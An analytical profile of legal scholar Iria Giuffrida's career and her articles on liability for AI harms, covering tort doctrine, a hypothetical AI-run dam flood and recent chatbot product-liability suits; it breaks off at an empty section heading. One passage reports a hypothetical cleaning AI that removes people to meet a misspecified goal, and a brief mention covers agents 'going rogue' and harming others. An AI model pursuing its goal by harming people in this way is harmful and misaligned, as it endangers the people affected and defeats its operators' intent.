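# Iria Giuffrida's career in AI law at William &amp; Mary Law School

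## Legal training and practice in Europe

Iria Giuffrida is a lawyer and legal scholar at William & Mary, a university in Williamsburg, Virginia. She teaches at its law school as a Professor of the Practice of Law, a post that usually goes to people known largely for their professional experience, and she also works in the university's central administration as Associate Provost for Faculty Affairs & Development. She studies the law of artificial intelligence and internet-connected devices, and her best-known article, from 2019, is about who is liable when an AI system causes harm. In *Iria Giuffrida*, a profile for the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative, a Virginia cybersecurity research network, she writes that she thinks about "the legal consequences when things go wrong (and sometimes they do)".

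Tort law largely determines who pays for an injury. It lets a person who suffers harm claim compensation from whoever is legally responsible, even if the two never had a contract. If a delivery van hits a cyclist because the driver was looking at a phone, the cyclist can sue for negligence, which is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. If the driver was careful but the brakes had a defect, the cyclist can sue the van's maker or seller under products liability, and in some cases will win even if the company took reasonable care. Proximate cause limits liability to harm that follows closely enough from the mistake or defect. A broken leg qualifies, but a shopkeeper who lost a sale because a customer was stuck in the resulting traffic jam probably can't recover anything. Courts often draw that line by asking what the driver could have foreseen. When software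 drives the van, it is harder to say whose carelessness, if anyone's, caused the crash.

Until 2017, Giuffrida litigated business disputes, and her work had nothing to do with AI.

### Catania, London and Williamsburg

Giuffrida began studying law in Italy and hated it, she recalled in Queen Mary University of London's *Alumni profile*, a July 2021 interview. She wanted to spend a year abroad through the European student exchange scheme Erasmus but could not get permission to apply. Her younger sister had already decided to study in the United Kingdom, so Giuffrida left Catania, in Sicily, for London, a move she has called the most courageous thing she has done. She chose Queen Mary because a woman in the registrar's office was kind to her. She had no early calling to be a lawyer, and law was "a means to an end" for someone who liked structure and solving problems.

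At Queen Mary she got her Erasmus year after all, at Leuven in Belgium, and in 2001 she earned an LL.B., the English undergraduate law degree, in English and European Law. By then she had studied law in Italy, England and Belgium. Italy and Belgium set out much of their private law in written codes, while English law in the same areas grew largely out of judges' decisions in earlier cases. A student who moves between them learns early that the outcome of a dispute can depend on where it is heard. Much of her later practice involved disputes of this kind.

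In November or December 2000, she learned that she had won the Drapers' scholarship, which paid for a year of study in the United States. She used it to study for an LL.M., a postgraduate law degree, at William & Mary, where she arrived two or three weeks before the attacks of September 11, 2001. She remembers that the attacks traumatized American and foreign students alike, but also that she enjoyed the school very much. She received the degree in 2002, according to William & Mary Libraries' *Iria Giuffrida LL.M. '02*.

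William & Mary then kept her on for the following academic year as a Visiting Assistant Professor of Law. She is the only LL.M. student to have taken such a post there straight after graduating, according to William & Mary Law School's *Professor Iria Giuffrida Receives John Marshall Award*. That year of teaching probably mattered more to her later career than the degree did, because it made her a colleague of the faculty as well as a former student.

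She then returned to Queen Mary for a doctorate in law, where she worked with Kenneth Armstrong, who later moved to Cambridge, and Nick Bernard. She received the Ph.D. in 2009. The subject of her thesis is not public.

### The 2004 article on courtroom technology

Giuffrida's first listed publication, *Legal, Practical and Ethical Implications of the Use of Technology in European Courtrooms*, appeared soon after her visiting year. The law school's *Bill of Rights Journal* printed it in April 2004 with the other papers from a symposium on courtroom technology. The symposium came out of a conference held in Williamsburg that February.

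Courtroom technology at that time included video links for distant witnesses, screens for showing evidence, electronic files in place of paper, and recordings of hearings. A court that hears a witness by video has to decide whether a judge or jury can assess testimony as well on a screen as in the room, and whether the other side can cross-examine properly. Filming hearings makes justice more open, but it also creates a lasting record of people who may never have wanted to be there. If only one party can afford a polished digital presentation, the judge may have to consider whether that is unfair to the other.

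Several of these topics had their own articles in the William & Mary Bill of Rights Journal issue *International Conference on the Legal and Policy Implications of Courtroom Technology* (2004). Nancy Gertner wrote about videoconferencing, Daniel Stepniak about public access to recordings of court proceedings, and Peter Blanck and two colleagues about technology for people with disabilities. Others reported on how far courts in Australia, Singapore, Canada and the United Kingdom had progressed, and Elizabeth Wiggins asked how much anyone knew about the effects. Only Giuffrida's article had European courtrooms in its title.

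The conference's clearest tie to the Courtroom 21 Project is Fredric Lederer, a William & Mary law professor who wrote the issue's introduction and its last article, on technology in major terrorism trials. The law school and the National Center for State Courts began Courtroom 21 in 1993 to study and teach the use of technology in court. It later became the Center for Legal and Court Technology (CLCT), with Lederer as its director. Giuffrida joined CLCT in 2017, thirteen years after writing for the symposium.

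The article shows that Giuffrida was writing about how new technology affects legal procedure, from a European perspective and for an American law school, long before her work on AI. Its significance is limited, though, because it was one of fourteen pieces in the issue, and her next listed publication, five years later, was about chemicals regulation.

Henry Brooke, an English appeal judge, spoke at the conference about England's experience with courtroom technology. When he put his address, *The legal and policy implications of courtroom technology* (2004), online in 2015, he added that progress had then virtually stopped for ten years, with paper overwhelming the courts while they had to cut staff. By 2015, he saw signs of improvement. Giuffrida was a litigator in London for much of that decade.

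### The European Ombudsman and private practice

Before she practiced law, Giuffrida also taught law in the United Kingdom and worked in Brussels for the European Ombudsman. Neither the dates nor her role at the Ombudsman's office is public.

The office handles complaints about maladministration, roughly bad or unfair conduct of public business, by the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the European Union. Any EU citizen, resident of a member state, or company with its registered office in one can complain, and the Ombudsman can also open an inquiry without a complaint. The European Parliament's *The European Ombudsman* adds that the Parliament elects the Ombudsman for the parliamentary term. The legal work differs from litigation because the office examines whether a public body behaved properly without the complainant having to bring a lawsuit.

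Giuffrida originally expected to become an academic. Near the end of her doctorate, she realized that she was lonely and did not feel she was having any impact. She said in the interview that this reflected a personal need and that other people do have an impact through scholarship. She also wanted to prove that she could make it as a lawyer in one of the most competitive legal markets in the world, where she had no network.

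She worked first in the London and Brussels offices of Dechert LLP, an international law firm, and later at Enyo Law LLP, a London firm that specializes in litigation. The dates of the two posts are not public. Her first notes for Dechert date from 2009, the year of her Ph.D., and she was leading research at CLCT from July 2017, so she practiced for roughly eight years.

Some of that work was litigation, and some was arbitration and mediation. In arbitration, the two sides agree to let a private tribunal make a binding decision. In mediation, a neutral person helps them look for a settlement but cannot impose one. The arbitrations Giuffrida worked on followed the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce and the London Court of International Arbitration. The disputes concerned competition law, international joint ventures, energy and construction. William & Mary's *Iria Giuffrida* also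 lists particular experience in complex cross-border financial services disputes, breaches of fiduciary duty and claims based on restitution. A fiduciary is someone who must put another person's interests first, such as a trustee or a company director. Restitution makes a defendant hand back a gain it had no right to keep, whereas tort damages normally compensate for a loss the defendant caused.

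These descriptions don't mention physical injury or defective products, the usual subjects of the tort law she would later apply to AI. But her practice gave her long experience with the more general problem of dividing a large loss among several companies when each has a contract and argues that another should pay. She learned to do this across legal systems. She is a solicitor in England and Wales, has qualified as one in Ireland, and can practice in New York. She also holds the CIPP/US, a professional certificate in American privacy law.

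### Competition law and cookies

Six publications from 2009 and 2010 show Giuffrida's European work in more detail. Five are on competition law, the rules that stop companies from fixing prices, dividing up markets or otherwise avoiding competition with one another. William & Mary Law School's *Iria Giuffrida* lists four of them as issues of *Dechert OnPoint*, the firm's series of legal updates. These are practical notes written to tell businesses about a change in the rules, rather than scholarship.

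The earliest, from 2009, is on what REACH meant for competition law. REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals, requires companies that register the same substance to share data about it. These companies are often rivals, and competition law limits what information rivals can share. Two of the 2010 notes also deal with competition law's limits on dealings between companies. One covers revised EU rules on cooperation between competitors. The other covers new rules for distribution agreements, the contracts between a supplier and the businesses that resell its goods, with attention to large buyers and internet sales.

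The remaining note, *First Cartel Settlement in the EU*, almost certainly concerns a decision of May 19, 2010 against ten makers of DRAM, a type of memory chip used in computers and servers. The companies had run a price cartel. Under the new settlement procedure, they acknowledged the facts in return for a 10% cut in their fines, which totaled about €331 million after the reduction, as the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2010) announced. Micron paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The procedure let the Commission, which enforces EU competition law, finish the case faster and move staff to others. Settling still leaves a company open to damages claims, because the fine goes to the public purse and customers who overpaid can sue with the company's admission already on record.

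The ten included American, Korean, Japanese, Taiwanese and German companies. Competition authorities on several continents can investigate a cartel like that, each with its own procedures and its own terms for companies that confess, and what a company admits to one authority may hurt it before another. The *ABA Handbook on Multijurisdictional Competition Law Investigations* (2010), from the American Bar Association, covers such investigations. The law school lists it as Giuffrida's only book.

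The sixth publication, *Cookies and consent: a new regime or business as usual?*, is the closest to her later research. This article on internet privacy appeared in 2009 in *World Data Protection Report*, a monthly for international businesses. Cookies are small files that a website places on a visitor's device, often to recognize the visitor later or to target advertising. In November 2009 the European Parliament approved changes to the EU's e-Privacy Directive that would require websites, with limited exceptions, to give notice and get consent before placing cookies. IAPP's *Changes to the European Union e-Privacy Directive* (2010) reported that the changes were causing a stir in online advertising and that the 27 member states were due to implement them by mid-2011.

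The question in Giuffrida's title was reasonable in 2009. A consent rule can change what companies do with data or just give users one more box to click, depending largely on how each country writes and enforces it. The problem is harder with connected devices, because many of them collect data all day and have no screen for requesting consent. Giuffrida did not follow up on the article at the time. After 2010, the next entry in her list of publications is from 2018, when she was back in Williamsburg.

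## The Center for Legal and Court Technology and the first article on AI

Giuffrida returned to Williamsburg in 2017 to work at the Center for Legal and Court Technology (CLCT), formerly the Courtroom 21 Project. The center received a grant that year to study the law of AI. Until then, it had worked mainly on how courts use technology.

### From courtroom equipment to AI

CLCT is a nonprofit that does research, training and consulting for courts and lawyers. It tests equipment in the law school's McGlothlin Courtroom, where judges, lawyers, witnesses, interpreters and jurors can take part remotely. In its "laboratory trials", law students act as counsel before real federal or state judges so that researchers can watch how a technology affects a case. The Justice Department and the US Navy have worked with CLCT on such trials, according to CLCT's *About Us*. CLCT also runs the Court Affiliates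 Program, a network of courts that receive its written material and attend its workshops and conferences, so it already had judges to teach when it took up AI.

Cisco Systems, which sells networking equipment, funded the AI work of the Center for Legal & Court Technology (CLCT) through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a California charity. CLCT was to use the grant to educate judges and lawyers, mainly in the European Union, the United States and Canada. CLCT's *AI & Cyber* lists the subjects as machine learning, large-scale data analytics and the Internet of Things (IoT), the everyday and industrial devices that collect data and exchange it over the internet. CLCT later secured a renewal. The size of the grant is not public.

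Lederer, the center's director, has called the move into AI probably its most important change. In *The Center for Legal & Court Technology*, a 2021 profile, he said the move happened "four-and-a-half to five years ago", or about 2016. CLCT dates the award to 2017, so Lederer may have been rounding or including the planning period.

Cisco had a practical reason to fund the work. In October 2018, it pointed out that an AI prediction device is not much use if a class-action lawsuit then bankrupts the companies that made, sold and used it. Cisco was also supporting similar work at the University of Texas, where Ken Fleischmann received $100,000 from a Cisco program on the legal implications of AI and the IoT, according to the Texas School of Information's *Grant To Boost Understanding Of Ethical, Political, And Legal Implications* (2019). Nothing public links CLCT's grant to that program. It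 was not unusual for Cisco to give through a charity. The company has a fund at the same foundation and used it to give $20 million toward work on homelessness, as Sustainable Brands' *Cisco to Provide Destination* reported.

CLCT spent the grant on staff, research, a course called "AI & More" and a law student writing competition with cash prizes. In October 2018 it held an international workshop on AI, the IoT and blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter. AI has since become a regular part of its work with courts. The agenda for its October 2026 conference, *AI & Courts*, has separate panels on what judges, court administrators and technologists would like to do with AI, followed by a panel for companies, including Anthropic and LexisNexis.

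### Giuffrida's return and her posts

William & Mary Law School's *Law School Offers New Course* attributes Giuffrida's return to the grant, which allowed CLCT to add her to its staff from the United Kingdom. The grant also allowed CLCT to add Nicolas Vermeys, a University of Montreal law professor who came for the 2017–18 academic year. The article does not explain why Giuffrida wanted to leave practice.

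The grant covered three legal systems, and each of the three professors knew one: Lederer American law, Vermeys Canadian law and Giuffrida EU law. Giuffrida had published nothing on AI, so CLCT probably wanted her more for her European experience than for any knowledge of the technology. Vermeys, who had a doctorate in cybersecurity, brought some technical knowledge.

The author notes to Giuffrida's articles give her titles at the time. *A Legal Perspective on the Trials and Tribulations of AI* (2018), written with Lederer and Vermeys, lists her as Visiting Assistant Professor of Law and CLCT's Associate Director for Research. In *Liability for AI Decision-Making* (2019), she is still a visiting professor but has become Deputy Director. *Keeping AI Under Observation* (2020), written with Taylor Treece, a former CLCT fellow, lists her as Professor of the Practice of Law and Deputy Director.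 William & Mary Law School's later announcement, *Professor Iria Giuffrida Named Assistant Dean for Academic & Faculty Affairs*, describes her as returning as Deputy Director and does not mention her earlier post as Associate Director for Research.

In 2020, Giuffrida moved from a visiting appointment to a regular one as Professor of the Practice of Law. In William & Mary Law School's *Iria Giuffrida Appointed Professor of the Practice of Law*, Lederer welcomed the appointment, praising her for seeing matters "from both a scholarly and pragmatic perspective".

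In all three articles, the authors disclose the Cisco-funded grant. Readers needed to know about it because Cisco sells equipment that connects devices and so has an interest in how the law treats harm that passes through those connections. The 2018 article also takes two examples from a book by Maciej Kranz, whom the authors identify as being from Cisco. That is not evidence that Cisco influenced their conclusions. Their main conclusion, that connecting devices makes harm harder to trace, is unlikely to help Cisco sell networking equipment.

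### A technological ecosystem

CLCT's research began with two findings. Most judges and lawyers knew little about AI, and those who dealt with it tended to consider each technology "in a vacuum", according to Cisco. The 2018 article mainly addresses the second finding. It appeared in the *Case Western Reserve Law Review* as a tribute to Paul Giannelli, an evidence scholar with whom Lederer had written a book. The authors found more than 2,500 law articles that already mentioned AI, and they offered theirs only as an introduction to the legal problems. They wanted to add that AI works within a technological ecosystem of sensors, connected devices, shared data and other software.

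The article starts by explaining what a learning system does. An algorithm is a set of rules that software follows, and machine learning is a computer's ability to change its own programming in response to new data. For example, a computer monitoring a factory might detect that people on the assembly line work better on cooler afternoons and lower the temperature from 69 to 67 degrees without being told to.

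Bad data can make such a system go wrong even if the algorithm is sound. Google's question-answering software once identified Barack Obama, a Christian, as a Muslim because it had gathered false information from websites. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter, was producing racist messages within 24 hours because users had bombarded it with them. Bad data is a harder problem for a court than bad code because an expert can inspect the code, at least in theory, but there may be too much data for anyone to work out what the system relied on.

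Connections make this worse because much of the data comes from devices that belong to someone else. In one example from Kranz's book, Goldcorp uses radio tags to track equipment and more than 1,000 workers in an underground gold mine in Canada. The system saves $1.5 million to $2.5 million in ventilation costs and finds people 45 to 50 minutes faster in an emergency. Giuffrida and colleagues imagine adding an algorithm that moves miners to more productive areas. With bad data, it could send them somewhere dangerous, even if the tags and the network worked perfectly. Without touching the code, an attacker could exploit the same weakness by adding false data and letting the system "learn itself into chaos".

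One of their examples concerns a computer's goal rather than its data. A computer assigned to keep a sidewalk clean might work out that people cause trash and remove the people, because its goal leaves out something its designers took for granted. To show that this can happen, they cite a 1981 death in a Japanese factory, where a robot's algorithm supposedly judged a worker to be a threat to its mission. The worry is reasonable, but the case supports it poorly, because factory robots of that period repeated programmed movements and almost certainly could not make such a judgment.

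The ecosystem idea belongs to all three authors. When the law school asked Giuffrida in 2018 for the most important point in the AI course, she described the integration of related technologies as "the AI eco-system", "as we call it". She capitalized the term in the 2019 article and cited the joint article for it. Engineers already thought of the IoT as a system of connected parts, and the authors quote a 2014 definition from the International Organization for Standardization that describes it this way. Legal writing on the IoT was mostly about privacy, but they asked instead what happens when the data is wrong.

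### Three possible legal statuses

Giuffrida and colleagues set out three legal statuses that lawmakers could give AI. The choice of status would affect whom a person injured by an AI system could sue.

The simplest approach is to treat AI as property, so that its user, owner or manufacturer is responsible. This would need little new legislation. Quebec's Civil Code already makes the custodian of an object liable for injury from its "autonomous act", unless the custodian proves he was not at fault. Giuffrida and her co-authors compare this to *res ipsa loquitur*, a common-law doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself. A custodian who was not at fault might pass the claim on to the manufacturer, and a court would then have to divide liability among the manufacturer, the programmer and whoever trained the system.

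The law could also treat AI as a semi-autonomous being, under rules like those for children, people with mental disabilities or agents acting for someone else. American courts usually judge a child's carelessness against the conduct of a reasonable child of the same age. It is hard to see an equivalent for a stock-trading program, and the article doesn't develop this option much.

The most ambitious choice is to treat AI as a fully autonomous being with legal personhood, the status that lets a corporation own assets, sue and be sued. The AI itself would then be liable, and lawmakers would have to make sure that it could pay. One model is an insurance scheme that Curtis Karnow proposed in 1996, in which developers would submit a program for certification and pay a premium that rose with the risk. A William & Mary law student suggested another model, the international fund that compensates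 victims of oil spills. Giuffrida and her co-authors think that legislators, who have set up such schemes before, could do this fairly easily, but they object that AI doesn't deserve legal personhood.

### Intelligence, reason and corporations

By 2018, IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and Google's AlphaGo had beaten the world champion at Go. Giuffrida and her co-authors did not think these wins brought AI any closer to being a legal person. They argue that the test in most jurisdictions is reason, which a person needs to make a contract or be liable for a wrong. They quote the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who described reason as the faculty for grasping the world and intelligence as the ability to manipulate it.

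They give two examples of intelligence without reason. Some people with savant syndrome can do remarkable calculations and still be legally incompetent, and Tay could write a coherent tweet without understanding why it was offensive. They also cite the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's argument that blame makes sense only for a being that can reflect on its actions as its own. Animals can't do this as far as anyone knows, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had compared the intelligence of most AI devices to a frog's. The authors conclude that AI, like frogs, should not be a legal person, at least for now. They suggest applying the tort law on animals if lawmakers don't want to treat AI as an inanimate object. Owners of wild animals are liable even if they weren't careless, while owners of domestic animals are usually liable only if the harm was foreseeable.

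The trouble with this argument is that corporations are legal persons too, and they make contracts and pay damages without having minds of their own. The article uses corporations as its model for the third status, then makes reason the test for it, and never explains how corporations pass. It could have distinguished the two cases on the ground that a corporation relies on the reason of its directors and employees, while an autonomous AI might act without any human deciding anything. This distinction is fair, but it would not rule out an AI with a human trustee.

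Their savant example suggests that they confuse personhood with legal capacity, the power to act for oneself in law. Reason matters for capacity, but a legally incompetent adult who may be unable to sign a contract can still own a house and sue through a guardian, as can a newborn baby. The Tay example is also less convincing now, since current language models can usually explain why a racist message is offensive. Hildebrandt's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on how well a system performs.

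If the aim is to compensate victims, it is more useful to ask whether an AI could pay. Giuffrida and her co-authors come close to this question in an uncomfortable passage on American slavery. They reject the legal scholar Lawrence Solum's comparison between denying AI personhood and denying slaves constitutional rights. But they note that some states made owners liable for every trespass by a slave. This rule made sense purely as compensation, because slaves had no means to pay. Computers have no property either. In the 2019 article, Giuffrida left out the reason test and treated the ability to hold assets as a minimum condition for personhood, which fits corporations much better than the reason test does.

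Giuffrida and her two co-authors predicted that the law would treat AI as property in the near future. Victims would sue the owner or operator, mainly for negligence and products liability. They were less sure that these claims would succeed. In a large failure, such as the collapse of a dam controlled by an AI system, a victim might be unable to prove who was at fault. The victim might also be unable to prove proximate cause, because the maker of one component may have had no way to foresee the harm. Treating AI as property does not solve these problems. Legal personhood, which they had rejected on philosophical grounds, might have a practical advantage here, because an insured AI could at least pay the victim without anyone having to trace the faulty part, provided it was clear which AI had failed.

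### Changing the law or writing it into code

The last part of the article discusses how to control AI without stifling it. It presents a choice between regulating through software and regulating through legislation, drawing on Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who argued in 1999 that governments can regulate the internet in both ways.

They are wary of legislation that tries to anticipate technology. Utah passed a law on digital signatures in 1995 and later repealed it, partly because it required a technology that turned out to be a poor choice. The District of Columbia's 2012 law on autonomous vehicles required a driver in the control seat, ready to take over at any moment. That ruled out driverless taxis and the car without a steering wheel or pedals that General Motors had just announced. The drafters may have intended this, or they may not have imagined such a car.

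The internet offers a more encouraging precedent. Congress passed a few laws specifically for it, but for most disputes courts and legislators applied or adjusted the rules they already had. The authors think one could do the same for AI, and they adapt a five-step test from the security expert Bruce Schneier. Lawmakers would ask:

1. Which rights do they want to protect?
2. What risks does AI pose to those rights?
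3. How well do current laws reduce those risks?
4. What new risks would come from applying those laws to AI?
5. What would those laws cost, including in lost innovation?

Most of this depends on the second step, which is also the hardest. Lawmakers can't tell whether current law deals with a risk until they have identified it, and according to the article, many of the risks come from interactions nobody foresaw.

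The alternative is to write legal limits into the software. A programmer can make an autonomous car obey the speed limit, which would eliminate speeding violations. This works well because a speed limit is a number. Negligence law requires reasonable care, which is much harder to program, and the authors don't discuss this difference.

Giuffrida and colleagues have their own doubt about machine learning, because a system that keeps learning can go beyond its original code and reach results that its programmers can't explain. A legislature could force a company to disclose the code after an accident, but this would not help much if the accident was caused by what the system had learned after the code was written, or by data from another company's device. Giuffrida and colleagues therefore leave the choice open between "rules, code, or both".

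## The articles on liability for AI decisions, 2019 and 2020

On February 15, 2019, Giuffrida spoke at a Fordham Law School symposium on AI, robotics and the law. The *Fordham Law Review* published the talk later that year as *Liability for AI Decision-Making*, again with support from the Cisco grant. In it, she calls herself a "cynical former litigator" and adds lawsuits to Benjamin Franklin's two certainties, death and taxes. She asks whether AI needs its own approach to liability, at least while people still make the final decision or oversee the system.

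### The smoke detector and the dam

A woman buys a cheap smoke detector that sends alerts to her phone over her home Wi-Fi. A year later, she finds that a hacker used the poorly secured detector to get into her computer and steal her banking data. The company had taken reasonable care of its own computers but had never thought of the detector as a risk.

It is clear how this harm happened, but proximate cause is harder to establish because a court has to decide whether the company should have foreseen the harm. Giuffrida cites *Palsgraf*, a 1928 New York case in which railroad employees helped a passenger onto a train, the passenger dropped a box of fireworks, and the explosion knocked a heavy scale onto a bystander. The railroad was not liable, even though its employees' actions led to the injury. The detector company would find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because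 hackers had already entered a casino's network through a sensor in a fish tank, and each such case makes later ones easier to foresee.

The second example, which Giuffrida borrowed from Lederer, is harder. A company replaces the human operators of a hydroelectric dam with an AI system 500 miles away. Sensors send it readings over the internet, and it constantly adjusts the flow of water. It also changes its own programming to produce the most electricity at the lowest cost while keeping the community safe, and it learns from systems at other dams. One night it fully opens the emergency floodgates and floods a thousand homes. The company investigates but can't tell which of these was the cause:

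- a flaw in the AI's design
- poor training
- faulty sensors
- a combination of data that nobody foresaw
- a wrong decision based on bad data from the sensors or another dam
- interference from outside, whether accidental or deliberate

The sensors come from several companies and may never have worked together before. American courts can divide damages among several wrongdoers, but only after someone has identified them.

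Giuffrida says a court can't infer negligence from the flood itself under *res ipsa loquitur*, as the homeowners might hope. The doctrine applies only when negligence is the one reasonable explanation, and an intruder could also explain the flood. She concedes in a footnote that poor cybersecurity might itself be the defect, in which case an intruder's involvement would not free the company from liability.

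She may be too pessimistic about the homeowners. Many American courts require only that an accident be of a kind that usually results from carelessness by someone in the defendant's position. The article also doesn't discuss *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1868 English case that made a reservoir owner liable, without proof of negligence, for flooding a neighbor's mine. American states differ on whether a similar rule covers dams, but where it does, the homeowners could recover from the dam company without knowing why the gates opened. The company would then have to work out which supplier to sue and would face the problem Giuffrida describes.

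### Four answers

Giuffrida finds roughly four answers in the legal literature, though she warns that they overlap.

One option is to give the AI legal personhood, so that a victim knows whom to sue. The AI would need assets, held directly or through a company acting for it. Even then, the homeowners might not be compensated, because an AI that opened the gates after a false reading might not be negligent, just as a human operator might not be. Personhood helps the homeowners only if the AI must pay regardless of fault, and a legislature could impose that rule on the dam company without making the AI a person.

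Others would make no new laws for AI and trust existing law to adapt. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, argued in 1996 that a course on "the law of the horse" would collect cases on horse sales, horse races and people kicked by horses, and miss the general principles behind them. Products liability is the main evidence that the law can adapt, because the victim usually has to prove only that the product caused the harm and that there was a reasonable way to avoid it. The homeowners would still have to show which product failed. It was also unclear in 2019 whether software was a product. Giuffrida knew of no case that had applied strict products liability to software, though a federal appeals court had suggested in 1991 that this might be possible.

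Under the same heading, she discusses a no-fault scheme for self-driving cars. A surcharge on each car would pay for a fund that victims could collect from without showing why the car hit them. This is probably the most practical idea in the article, but it does not really leave AI alone, since a legislature would have to create the fund. The scheme suits cars better than dams because millions of similar cars can share the cost.

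Giuffrida calls the third answer "robot common sense". She uses the phrase both for courts adapting ideas such as reasonableness to AI and for AI learning better judgment from experience. In practice, it means accepting some harm now because later systems may be better than the alternatives. She illustrates it with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision. A judge had sentenced a man after considering a score from COMPAS, software that predicts whether someone will reoffend. The defendant argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the code was a trade secret. The court upheld the use of COMPAS because the judge had made the decision, the score was only one factor, and the defendant knew which questions had produced the data. Giuffrida also reads the court as implying that human sentencing has many flaws and that software can at least improve.

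*Loomis* is weak support for accepting injuries caused by AI. The case was about whether a sentence was fair, and a human judge made the final decision, whereas the AI controlled the floodgates without human review. Giuffrida's own footnotes also give reasons to doubt the hope that AI will improve. One cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who found COMPAS no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Another includes a warning that a system may keep repeating its bias. Giuffrida is also skeptical about relying on robot common sense in criminal cases.

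The last answer comes mainly from Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who proposed in 2019 to start with the type of harm rather than the wrongdoer. They distinguish seven types: unavoidable, deliberate, defect-driven, misuse, unforeseen, systemic and collateral. No-fault compensation might suit the unavoidable risks of self-driving cars, while a lawsuit might suit a harm that a company knowingly accepted because preventing it would have cost more. This approach doesn't help much with the dam, because nobody can say whether the flood came from a defect, misuse or something unforeseen.

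Lemley and Casey also argue that the threat of damages works on people because they want to avoid punishment, but won't work on software. Programmers would have to write the cost of each harm into the system as a number. At the dam, they would have to decide how much extra electricity justifies a given risk of flooding. Companies do respond to the threat, but Giuffrida notes that they may find settlements cheaper than safety and pass the cost on to customers.

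### "Do no harm"

Giuffrida describes her survey as "free from normative implications", so it does not favor any of the four answers. In the last part of the article, however, she suggests that the medical duty to "do no harm" could guide the early years of AI. In her view, society should identify and discourage the major predictable harms, "perhaps" compensate for them, and keep reviewing its approach, instead of trying to build a full system of compensation. She also calls some form of regulation "inevitable and certainly desirable". Denno and Surujnath (2019), in *Foreword*, the introduction to the symposium issue, treat her suggestion as a new approach of her own.

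Strictly speaking, she does not contradict herself, because the disclaimer covers only the survey. The recommendation also suits the dam case, because if nobody can find out afterward why the gates opened, it makes sense to focus on keeping them shut. Without knowing which failure would come first, a regulator could require a person to approve any full opening, or require the company to test sensors from different makers together.

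The recommendation is harder to reconcile with her own discussion of costs and benefits. One page earlier, she writes that regulators will have to decide how much harm to allow in return for the benefits of AI. Taken literally, "do no harm" would allow none, which would keep self-driving cars off public roads. She also names compensation as one of the two main aims of American tort law, but her "perhaps" gives a thousand flooded households little assurance of receiving it. She seems to be putting prevention first as a temporary measure, which is reasonable, but she doesn't defend that position against the four answers.

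Giuffrida turns to codes of ethics for guidance on regulation. The European Commission's expert group listed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Chinese principles from 2019 also mention privacy and dignity, but she connects the principles to the government's concern with security and its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. She sees private companies taking the lead in the United States. Google, for example, did not seek to extend a Pentagon contract after its employees objected. She doesn't use any of these codes to derive a rule about who should pay after an accident.

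### Physicians and the standard of care

The 2020 essay with Treece deals with medicine, where physicians are liable for malpractice if their care falls below that of a reasonably prudent physician. New York compares them with specialists in the same locality, while many other states use a national standard. Giuffrida and Treece knew of no medical AI case, pending or decided, so they relied on other scholars' predictions and on cases about older technology.

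Some scholars expect courts to judge physicians by the quality of their care, whether or not they used AI. A radiologist would have to find the tumors that a competent radiologist would find, and using AI would add little risk of liability. Others expect AI to become part of reasonable care, as x-rays did, once it is widely available and more accurate than physicians alone. A physician who did not use it could then be liable. High prices could delay this, as could rules that compare physicians only with local colleagues. But hospitals can get AI through the cloud, so they will find it hard to argue that they had no access to it.

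The closest precedent in the essay is *Johnson v. Hillcrest Health Center*, which the Oklahoma Supreme Court decided in 2003. A patient's lab results were in the wrong paper charts, but they were also on the hospital's electronic system. Until then, a physician could safely rely on the paper chart. As Giuffrida and Treece read the decision, the court effectively required physicians to check the electronic record as well.

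The analogy works best for AI that retrieves information or gives warnings. An AI's diagnosis is an opinion that may be wrong, unlike a lab result, which a physician can look up. Giuffrida and Treece recognize this, writing that even if the law comes to require physicians to consult AI, courts may still have to decide whether it was reasonable to follow or reject an unexpected recommendation.

### AI as a product in American courts

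Since 2019, American courts have become more willing to treat software as a product. In Garcia (2025), a mother sued the chatbot company Character Technologies and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The defendants argued that products liability could not apply because the Character.AI app was a service. In May 2025, a federal trial court in Florida let the claim proceed. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of an age check and characters that imitated human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The court also discussed a 2022 Florida decision that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product.

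The court had to assume at that stage that the mother's allegations were true, so the ruling did not make anyone liable. But Giuffrida's statement that no case had applied strict products liability to software now needs a qualification. The court also let the mother pursue Google as a component maker, partly because of its alleged role in building the underlying model. Similar reasoning could let the flooded homeowners sue the suppliers of the dam's sensors, although they would still have to show which sensor was defective.

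Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the line between design and expression is illusory, because one can't discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This objection is serious for chatbots, which produce words, but much weaker for an AI that opens floodgates, so the court's reasoning may fit Giuffrida's dam better than it fits Character.AI.

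Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, presents the ruling as part of a wider move toward examining how software is designed and how it works. But *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will extend strict liability to language models. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. A negligence claim, however, doesn't depend on whether the platform is a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported that California has coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI over psychological harm. OpenAI has told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT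 Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Even if the plaintiffs win that argument, they will have to prove causation. A family with the chat logs knows what the chatbot wrote but has to prove that it led to the death. The homeowners below the dam know that the open gates caused the flood, but not why the gates opened.

AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision, may produce more cases like the dam. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm other people. Several US senators want to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

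### Proof under the EU's new directive

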